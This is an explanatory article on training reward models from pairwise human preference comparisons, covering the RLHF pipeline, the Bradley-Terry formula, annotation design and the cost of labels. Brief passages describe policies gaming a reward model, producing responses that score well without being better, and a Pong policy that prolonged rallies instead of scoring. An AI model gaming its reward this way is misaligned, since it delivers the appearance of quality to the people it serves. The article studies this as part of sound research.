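# Learning reward models from pairwise preference comparisons: what the labels cost and how one score is fitted to them

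## What a reward model is and why it is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements, usually of the form "response A is better than response B", and then use its scores to train or steer a second model, called the policy. The policy can be a chatbot, a coding agent or, in the early experiments, a simulated robot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

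In reinforcement learning, a policy does something and receives a number, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes whatever earned high rewards more likely. In a video game, the reward can come from the game itself. A request like "explain this diagnosis to my father" has no built-in score, and training involves far too many attempts for a person to grade them all. So people judge a limited sample of responses, the reward model generalises from that sample, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained game-playing and robot-control policies this way, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did.

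### The pipeline, once through

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example to follow from start to finish because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers for each stage.

The researchers started with prompts, mostly requests that customers had typed into a test page for OpenAI's earlier models. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts so that it would follow instructions, which gave them a first policy.

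Next, to collect data for the reward model, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses, so ranking four responses gives the results of six comparisons, and ranking nine gives the results of 36. The judgement on a single comparison is called a label, and whoever gives it is called an annotator.

The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, its last layer changed to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. The researchers adjusted its parameters until the response the annotator preferred tended to get the higher score.

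The policy was then trained on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. It wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the algorithm adjusted the policy to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because the scores only approximate human judgement, and a policy optimised too strongly for them produces responses that score well without being better.

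Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from fine-tuning on written demonstrations, but the comparisons also contributed, since annotators preferred the final model to one fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

The last two stages can be repeated with fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses, since older comparisons may not be enough. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, one of their policies for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies. Data from the model currently in training is called "on-policy", and most teams try to collect it.

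### Better, or how good?

An ordinal judgement, such as "B is better than A", only puts things in order, while a cardinal judgement, such as "B deserves 4 out of 5", places one thing on a scale. Nathan Lambert illustrates both in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. An annotator can give a sentence about Paris four out of five on its own, or can compare a bare "Paris." with a fuller answer and pick the fuller one.

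Two arguments for comparisons often run together, and they support different things.

One reason given for using comparisons is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, nobody can write out the joint movements that make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip, but anyone can watch two clips of a second or two and say which is closer to a backflip. Christiano and colleagues taught the robot to do it with 900 such comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. This is a good reason to ask people to judge rather than demonstrate, but it doesn't favor comparisons over ratings, since a person could also have rated each clip separately.

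The argument against marks is that people use scales differently, and that the same person uses them differently on different days. Suppose two annotators read the same two explanations of a tax rule. One gives them 3 and 4, and the other gives them 4 and 5. They agree about which explanation is better, but in the pooled ratings the first annotator's mark for the better explanation is the same as the second annotator's mark for the worse one. If they are asked to compare the explanations instead, the difference in generosity doesn't affect their answers.

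In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an early post on Arbital, Paul Christiano also points out that a rating depends on what the rater thinks the system could have done, but a rater looking at one response can't see the alternatives. Ratings also have to be sensitive enough to register small improvements and consistent from one judgement to the next, and these requirements conflict. The problem is severe early in training, when nearly every response is poor and nearly every honest rating is at the bottom of the scale. A comparison can still show which of two poor responses is better.

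Christiano and colleagues reported from experience that they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", but their measured test used a simulated judge with access to the exact true reward. On the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to the judge's comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the judge's scores; on the Atari games, neither was reliably ahead. Since the judge's scores were exact, inconsistent scoring can't explain the robotics result. The cause was probably that true rewards varied widely in size on those tasks, which makes raw numbers hard to predict. Comparisons thus have a second, technical advantage, but the test doesn't show whether humans give them more consistently than scores, a claim that remains plausible and widely shared.

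Comparisons also leave out information. They show only that one response was better than another, not whether either was good. As Lambert points out, every response to a prompt may be wrong, or every one right, and an annotator will still pick a winner. A plain choice also doesn't show how much better the winner was. Many teams therefore ask for a graded answer ("much better", "slightly better") or collect separate ratings, but nearly all of them reduce this to a plain choice before training the reward model.

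### The formula and where it came from

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Almost everyone makes the same one, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores of the two responses. The probability that an annotator chooses A is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B) equal the score gap, $s_A - s_B$. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator chooses A. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. The probability depends only on the gap, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The derivation is in the later section on turning choices into scores.

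The idea is much older than AI. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", a way to build a scale from paired choices alone. He applied it to weights and handwriting specimens, and soon afterwards to attitudes such as views on capital punishment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the version above in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s to rank players in a tournament.

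In all of this early work, the items form a fixed list and each item gets its own score. This doesn't work for a chatbot, which rarely writes the same response twice. A reward model computes the score from the content of the response, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen. Researchers had fitted reward functions to preferences before 2017, mostly on small problems or with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues did it with deep neural networks, on more complex tasks than earlier methods had handled. Other groups then applied the method to text, mainly summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to almost any customer request.

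Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons and the same formula but trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. The score is implicit in the trained policy. Apart from an added constant for each prompt, it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

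### Beside rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can score the output without asking a human, by comparing a sum with the right answer or running code against a set of tests. Training on such signals, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and coding. This raises the question of where reward models are still needed.

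In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small base model (4 billion parameters) several times, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, and varied only which prompts they used and the source of the reward. Their reward model was an existing one trained on preference data. The table shows some of their results. MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming, and are scored by percentage correct. AlpacaEval 2 covers open-ended requests and is scored by how often a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline, corrected for length.

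| Training prompts | Reward from | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checking program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

On mathematics and code the choice hardly matters, though the checking program kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems. This is surprising, because the model in the last row never trained against a correct answer. On open-ended requests the difference is large, but only when training combines open-ended prompts with a reward model. The last column may overstate this difference, because the judge was another language model and may favour the same features as the reward model. But on a second benchmark the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting.

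Comparisons are still necessary where there is no reference answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear, whether the tone suits the person asking, or which of two summaries leaves out the wrong things. Developers in 2026 use checkers for tasks that have them and reward models for the rest. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes one reward system for tasks with a checker and another, trained on preference pairs, for tasks without. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), each training sample likewise goes either to a checker or to a reward model, for which the company collected new preference data.

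The reward model itself has changed. For tasks that no program can check, both companies now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a response before giving a verdict. The older "scalar" kind returns a number straight away. Some generative reward models judge responses in pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every response to a prompt with every other, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses. StepFun and NVIDIA's later model compare each response with one fixed reference response, which takes 16.

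Scalar reward models can still outperform the newer generative ones at some sizes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models did better at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved a lot between 7 and 32 billion. Generative models also still use comparisons. StepFun trains its generative model on preference pairs with much the same loss as a scalar one, and converts the model's verdicts into a Bradley-Terry win rate. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) largely on two collections of human preferences.

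The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest the other way, giving up scalar reward models altogether for its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models. The policy itself acts as the judge, using written rubrics, and DeepSeek says this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". If that holds up elsewhere, projects could need to buy considerably fewer labels, though each one would matter more.

### The decisions, in order

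Someone who sets out to build a reward model has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Whether the task needs one. If a program can check the answer, that is usually cheaper.
2. Which prompts to use, which models should write the responses, what exactly to ask about each pair, and whom to ask.
3. How much to spend, which depends on what a label costs.
4. How to turn choices into scores. Bradley-Terry is the default, but it is an assumption and can be wrong.
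5. Whether to buy one label for each of many comparisons, or repeated labels on fewer.
6. Which network to train, and how to keep it from memorising a small set of labels.
7. What to label next, once a first reward model exists, and which comparisons an AI annotator can take over.
8. What to do when annotators disagree because they want different things, and whether a single score can still serve them all.
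9. How to tell whether the reward model is good enough to train a policy on.

Lambert warns that a team should have its training code and evaluations running before the first paid labels arrive. Suppliers deliver labels in weekly batches, and labels that a team can't use right away tend to go stale.

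## Setting up the comparisons: prompts, responses, question and annotators

Before labelling starts, a team has to decide where the prompts come from, which models write the responses, how many responses an annotator sees at once, what question to ask, and who should answer it. Companies publish little about these decisions. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's labelling in enough detail to follow each decision, although their 2022 account is no guide to current practice.

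### Where the prompts come from

The best prompts are usually the ones the finished policy will receive, but a new project may not have any. OpenAI's customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once customers could try an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's test page, they began sending their own requests. In the end, contractors wrote about a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, and customers wrote the rest.

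Almost half of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for a piece of writing, while only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, the kinds of task that academic datasets test. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and never split a customer's prompts between the training and test sets.

Prompts written to order can cover rare or dangerous requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowd workers (people who take small paid jobs through online marketplaces) held conversations with Anthropic's models to provide comparisons for an early version of Claude. The worker wrote a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation.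 Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, while others tried to provoke harmful answers, which people would do much less often in a log of normal use.

In this arrangement, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should do the two jobs, since the prompt's writer may favour a response that agrees with them. Separating the roles is hard in a live conversation, because someone has to choose a response before the next message.

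Using public logs avoids some of this work. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) took prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled them by topic, complexity and language to get about 40,000 comparisons. They didn't want text written by ChatGPT in the data, so they had models they chose themselves rewrite the chatbot's earlier turns. As a result, a user's follow-up question may not quite fit the new answer before it.

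### Which models write the responses

Lambert uses "on-policy" for responses from the current family of models, not only from the latest version of the policy. On-policy data is useful because models differ in phrasing, layout and errors, and the reward model needs to tell apart the responses that its own policy will write.

Reward models can misjudge responses outside that range. Bai and colleagues trained theirs only on model-written responses, then tested them on pairs written by people. In one pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the first response, the writer admits not knowing. The second is a fluent explanation that gets some facts wrong, including the number of electoral votes needed to win. The reward models scored the second response much higher. The researchers suspected that it was too unlike the training data, although labels that favored confident answers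 could have had the same effect.

Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in rounds to keep up with a changing policy. It collected the first 44,000 with its starting model. For another 52,000, it used the same model but had a first reward model pick the best of (usually) 16 responses to show the crowd worker. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with RLHF, which the company replaced roughly every week for five weeks. Crowd workers preferred the models trained with this last batch. The workers had probably improved by then, but a controlled experiment with a fixed amount of data supported the result.

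A preference dataset built for general use can't be on-policy, meaning that its responses can't all come from the model each user is training. Wang and colleagues used 17 models, from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and always paired responses from two different models. That variety suits a reward model that will score many different policies. A team training one policy does better with its own model's responses, and Lambert cites research that found them particularly important for effective RLHF. Pairing models of very different strength is also risky, because a reward model can predict many labels just by recognising the stronger model's style.

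Sometimes the way a team generates the responses determines the label. Lambert gives the example of a prompt with a checkable condition, such as answering in lower case. The team generates one response with the condition in the prompt and one without it, then gives the reward model both responses with the prompt that includes the condition. A program can confirm which response meets the condition, so no annotator is needed.

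### Two responses, a ranking, or the best of N

Showing two responses is the simplest option, but ranking more at once saves reading time. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine responses read nine, whereas judging the same 36 pairs separately would have meant reading 72. However, the comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, which matters when training the network. Long rankings are also tiring. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, knew of evidence that annotators agree best when they see several outputs together, but showed only two at a time because they expected five full responses to be too much.

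A third method is best-of-N. The model writes N responses, a judge picks the best one, and the training data pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. When N is 2, this is an ordinary comparison. A larger N gives better winners, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, found only partial support for the idea that it also gives better data.

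Let $F(y)$ be the fraction of the model's responses to a prompt that are no better than response $y$. For $y$ to be the best of N, the other $N-1$ responses all have to be worse, which happens with probability of about $F(y)^{N-1}$. Pukdee and colleagues first analysed a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. There, the Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of how often a response appears as the chosen one relative to how often it appears as the rejected one, plus a constant. If no single response is very likely, this gives approximately

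$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

For a response at the 90th percentile of quality and another at the 60th, the score gap with N = 2 is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.4, which gives the better one a 60% chance of winning. With N = 8 the gap is seven times as large and the chance is 94%. The order is correct in both cases, but reversing it takes more estimation error when the gap is larger. In the practical versions the chosen response is always better than the rejected one, so the formula doesn't hold exactly, but the learned scores approach it as N grows.

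The drawback of a large N is that two middling responses are hardly ever compared. Nearly every winner comes from the very top of the range, and in the best-versus-worst version nearly every loser comes from the very bottom. Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which is how well the comparisons in the training data determine the score differences that matter in the test. As N grows, the score gap grows in proportion, but connectivity can shrink exponentially.

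In the synthetic experiment, a larger N did better with little data but worse with a lot. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, with responses from a small Llama model, a larger N again helped when data was scarce, but with more data a smaller N only matched it. An existing reward model, not people, provided the labels in this second experiment.

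They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, and a smaller N when labels are cheap, using the saved generation budget for more pairs.

This advice depends on how much work it takes to find the best response. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons, not the roughly $\log_2 N$ that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. With 16 responses, that means 15 comparisons over four rounds. On the real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 were as good as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. If people ran those knockouts, the first dataset would take 30,720 comparisons and the second 8,192. The second also needs only half as many generated responses. A larger N therefore saves human effort only where people can pick out the best response almost at a glance. That may be true of images, the example Pukdee and colleagues give, but it is rarely true of long texts.

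The analysis is more useful on how far apart in quality the responses should be. In the formula, the gap between two responses depends on how many others fall between them. Generating many mediocre answers, which are flawed but not dangerous, should therefore help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing the share of responses in different quality bands, with N = 4. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy. Adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially, and also lowered it on grade-school mathematics and general requests.

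### The answer scale

The simplest question is a forced choice, which allows only "A is better" or "B is better". Most teams offer more than this.

| Used for | Possible answers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-style comparisons | Five points, with a tie in the middle | On Arena itself, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, votes rank the models |
| Early Claude | Eight points, no tie | Weakest preferences dropped, the rest reduced to a plain choice |
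| HelpSteer3-Preference | Six points, no tie, plus "neither response is valid" | Labels averaged; averages that round to zero left out of reward-model training |
| InstructGPT | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses, ties encouraged | Ties dropped |

A scale with an even number of points forces the annotator to favor one response. But Bai and colleagues then discarded the weakest preferences, so the middle of their scale worked much like a tie. Wang and colleagues also offered no tie option, but still got some ties when averaging labels, because one annotator could answer "slightly better" for A and another could answer the same for B. Allowing ties from the start records close calls more accurately. The pattern of ties also gives some information about disagreement, which is discussed later with repeated labels.

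Reducing the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" discards how strong each preference was and which pairs were tied. Suppose that in one comparison, one response invents the dose of a medicine and the other gives it correctly, while in another comparison, two good explanations differ only in their opening sentence. An annotator would answer "much better" to the first and "slightly better" to the second, but after the reduction both count the same. Without the ties, the training data contains no direct evidence that two responses deserve the same score.

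The strengths may not be fully reliable, though. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working for the company Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while those working for another supplier, Translated, gave ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier. If the training differed, "slightly better" from one supplier would mean the same as "better" from the other.

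### What to ask

The question "Which response is better?" leaves annotators to decide how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness. OpenAI told its contractors what to prioritise, but changed the order during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers "really care about". The instructions that OpenAI published are for the final evaluations, so they don't describe how contractors labelled the reward model's training data. OpenAI later deleted the full document, but Lambert recovered it and keeps a copy on his site.

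Under the instructions, a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't ramble. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response says that she didn't, rather than "it's not totally clear." When these criteria conflict, annotators should prefer the more helpful response if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

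OpenAI also stopped asking annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guessing about how someone would use it. Annotators instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Anthropic took the opposite approach and mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for the lack of definitions. It did ask about helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness labels, and the reverse was also true. Labels from a single question about overall quality would not have shown this conflict.

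The wording also affects later comparisons when the conversation continues from the chosen response. Workers who were trying to provoke harm had to choose the more harmful response, so their conversations grew steadily more harmful. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few examples of responding well to such provocation, and Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to ask workers for the better response.

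### Whom to ask

OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive text in a screening test, and the researchers checked how closely these labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive content. The researchers trained those who passed and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The screened contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired through the same suppliers but not screened, agreed on 77.3%. The screening doesn't seem to have improved consistency, although its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content.

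Anthropic's crowd workers were faster to recruit but agreed with the researchers less often. Bai and colleagues assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they selected workers for the quality of their conversations and didn't check their labels. They later found that the researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because training on many labels averages out some individual mistakes.

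Harder prompts need expert annotators. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use a language model, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). This is partly because Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying labels and the comparisons with the largest disagreements.

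A product's users can compare responses to their own requests, and they know best what they wanted. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses and asks which they prefer, which produces a huge number of labels. But users have no particular reason to read both responses carefully, and the company can't insert test questions with known answers because the users write the prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from two different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose that attentive people prefer model A's response with probability $\mu$. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, then chooses A with probability

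$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and someone clicking at random 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their history, and the team keeps only the labels from attentive users. The algorithm needs at least a few dozen labels per user to work well. In its simplest form, it also assumes that model A's advantage is the same on every user's prompts, so an attentive user whose prompts suit model B would look inattentive.

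### How design faults show up in the labels

Annotators look for ways to avoid the effort of checking facts. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred responses with broken links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

Confident tone has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Separate groups of crowd workers then rated the responses' overall quality, marked their errors and rated how assertive they sounded. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. But the researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, and found that the crowd workers had missed factual errors and had missed more of them in assertive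 responses. The workers rated responses and marked errors rather than choosing between two responses, but an annotator who overlooks an error in one task is likely to overlook it in the other. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly motivated annotators, or several annotators per response.

Length is harder to judge, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Samia Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The preference was attributed to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. A team can instruct annotators not to reward padding, as OpenAI did. It can also count how often the longer response wins, and have annotators compare some pairs of similar length to see whether they still prefer the same other qualities.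 Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than flattery, which annotators may like without noticing.

Some annotators also favour whichever response they see first. If one model's responses always appear first, the reward model will learn to score that model's style higher. The usual remedy is to randomise the order. Individual labels are still biased, but the bias no longer favours any particular kind of response, so it acts as noise.

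Averaging the labels is a quick way to check whether they favour one position. HelpSteer3-Preference labels run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged −0.003 overall and −0.128 for code. The code average is small, but across 8,857 comparisons it is about six times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that annotators may have leaned towards the first response, or that stronger models may have appeared first more often. A team could distinguish between these explanations by recording which model wrote each response and where it appeared.

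## What a label costs

The price of a label depends mostly on how long someone needs to read two responses and choose between them, and on what that person's time costs. The buyer also pays for the prompts and responses, for the annotators' training, and for labels that turn out to be unusable. Together, these give

$$\text{total cost} = \text{comparisons} \times (\text{fixed cost per comparison} + \text{labels per comparison} \times \text{cost per label}) + \text{set-up cost}$$

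or, in symbols, $C = n(f + kc) + S$.

The fixed cost $f$ covers finding a prompt and generating two responses, which a team does once per pair, no matter how many people judge it. The cost per label $c$ covers reading and deciding, plus any review of the label. If a reviewer on the same wage repeats one label in ten, $c$ rises by about a tenth. The set-up cost $S$ covers writing instructions, recruiting and training annotators, and running trials.

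Discarding bad labels raises the price of each label kept, and collecting new comparisons after the policy changes increases $n$, so neither expense has a separate term.

### Prompts and responses

The fixed cost can be close to zero. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to write both the users' messages and the responses for more than 100,000 comparisons. This cost $15.56 at commercial prices, or about 0.015 cents per comparison. Larger models and longer responses cost more, and so do prompts from real users, because someone has to remove duplicates and personal information.

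For professional work, the fixed cost can be most of the total cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Experienced practitioners based the tasks on their own work, often included reference files, and supplied a finished product for each task to compare with the models' output. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews. A team training a reward model could do without the finished product, but it would still need someone to write realistic requests and prepare the files.

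### Time and wages

Cheap labels take a few seconds each. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers £9 an hour to answer two yes/no questions about German TikTok comments, which were typically about 14 words long. In the main round, six people labelled comments 6,650 times in 18 paid hours, or about once every ten seconds. The project cost $416 for 5,000 comments, including a qualifying test, a pilot and the platform's fee, which was a quarter of the bill. That is about 8 cents per comment, but only 5 cents per label, because some comments had three or six labels.

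Labels cost more when the question takes more thought. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people whether the word "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, one particular person or nobody in particular. Crowd workers labelled 48 comments in about an hour at £15 an hour, or about 41 cents per label.

Neither of these tasks involved comparing two responses, which usually takes more reading. In 2023, Google's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used that rate to estimate that one label comparing two summaries of a Reddit post would cost $0.67, based on an average of 304 words for the post and both summaries. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and any extra pay for experts. At the same rate, comparing two 500-word answers to a 50-word question would cost about $2.30.

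Comparisons of code and specialist answers cost more than length alone would explain. An annotator may have to run two programs to compare them properly, and programs that look equally good can differ in a case that neither the user nor the annotator thought of. Judging medical or legal answers requires someone who can notice what is missing. Fewer people can do this work, and they can earn more elsewhere. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, buyers also have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. A buyer who would rather wait and label a later model's outputs can't always move the date, because the supplier has already planned its workforce.

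In GDPval, specialists took more than an hour over each comparison, reading the request and its reference files before judging the reports, spreadsheets or slides produced in response. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, about a year's work for one person. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the experts who wrote the tasks were well paid, but don't give any pay figures. At an assumed $50 an hour, each label would cost over $50, about a thousand times as much as a label for a TikTok comment. These labels were for evaluating models, but judging the same work to train a reward model would take just as long.

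Ordinary chatbot comparisons cost far less. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that commissioning data similar to that of a 2022 project by Deep Ganguli and colleagues would cost $1.30 to $1.55 per example in labour alone. They derived the figure from that project's spending of at least $60,000 on crowd workers for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The workers were trying to provoke harmful answers from chatbots, so the price includes writing messages as well as judging the replies.

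Banerjee and colleagues then apply $1.30 to every human dataset in their study, which probably makes some of them look too cheap. An average example in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is 180 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while one in HelpSteer3 is 1,052. HelpSteer3 also needed qualified annotators. They checked their conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but a realistic price for HelpSteer3 could be well above $1.60.

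### More responses per prompt

A team can get more comparisons from a prompt by generating more responses to it. This spreads the cost of the prompt over more pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With $K$ responses there are

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each response can meet $K-1$ others and each meeting involves two of them. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and eighteen make 153. Doubling the number of responses therefore roughly quadruples the labelling bill if annotators judge every pair separately.

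Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent put the cost of human labelling at ¥6.3 per pair in *HRLAIF*, a little under a dollar at the time. Three annotators judged each pair, so one label cost ¥2.1. They give a total of about ¥150 for a prompt with nine responses, but nine responses make 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at ¥6.3 each. They don't explain the difference. Even at ¥150 per prompt, labelling all 18,500 of their prompts would have cost nearly ¥2.8 million.

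Annotators can rank responses without judging every pair. They can place the responses in order one at a time, comparing each new response with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. For nine responses this takes at most 21 comparisons, or about ¥132 at ¥6.3 each, and the results for the remaining pairs follow from the order. The method assumes that annotators are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An early mistake can put a response in the wrong place relative to several others.

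The inferred results also add no new judgements. A team that pays for 21 comparisons and infers another 15 has 36 rows of training data, but any errors in the 21 carry over into the inferred ones.

### The price of an AI label

An AI label costs as much as the text that the model reads and writes. In 2023, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written. Lee and colleagues estimated 830 tokens for the instructions, post and summaries, and 61 for the model's reasoning. They allowed for two passes, with the summaries swapped in the second to cancel out any preference for the first position:

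$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

In July 2026, a commercial service charged 29 cents per million tokens read and 59 cents per million written for Qwen-3-32B, the open model that Banerjee and colleagues used as a judge. At those rates, the same number of tokens would cost about $0.0006, a hundredth of the 2023 price.

The table compares human and AI prices for the same kind of task.

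| Source | Date of prices | What the price buys | Human | AI | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | One comparison of two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | All pairs of nine responses | ¥150 | ¥0.32 | 470 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Late 2025 | Yes/no answers on one short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | 80 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2022 (human), 2026 (AI) | One comparison of chatbot responses | $1.30 | $0.010 | 130 |
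| Banerjee and colleagues | 2022 (human), 2026 (AI) | One comparison of summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |

The ratios vary partly because the prices cover different amounts of work. Li and colleagues counted three people per pair, while Banerjee and colleagues counted 32 votes by the AI judge and took the majority. Those votes accounted for about $1,053 of the $1,068 bill for the chatbot comparisons, or about 0.03 cents each.

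It isn't clear that they needed so many votes. On average, 92% of the votes on a chatbot comparison agreed with the final majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. In an experiment with an older model, Lee and colleagues found that labels made by averaging 16 randomly varied answers agreed with human labels less often (73% to 76% of the time) than labels from a single answer without random variation (78%).

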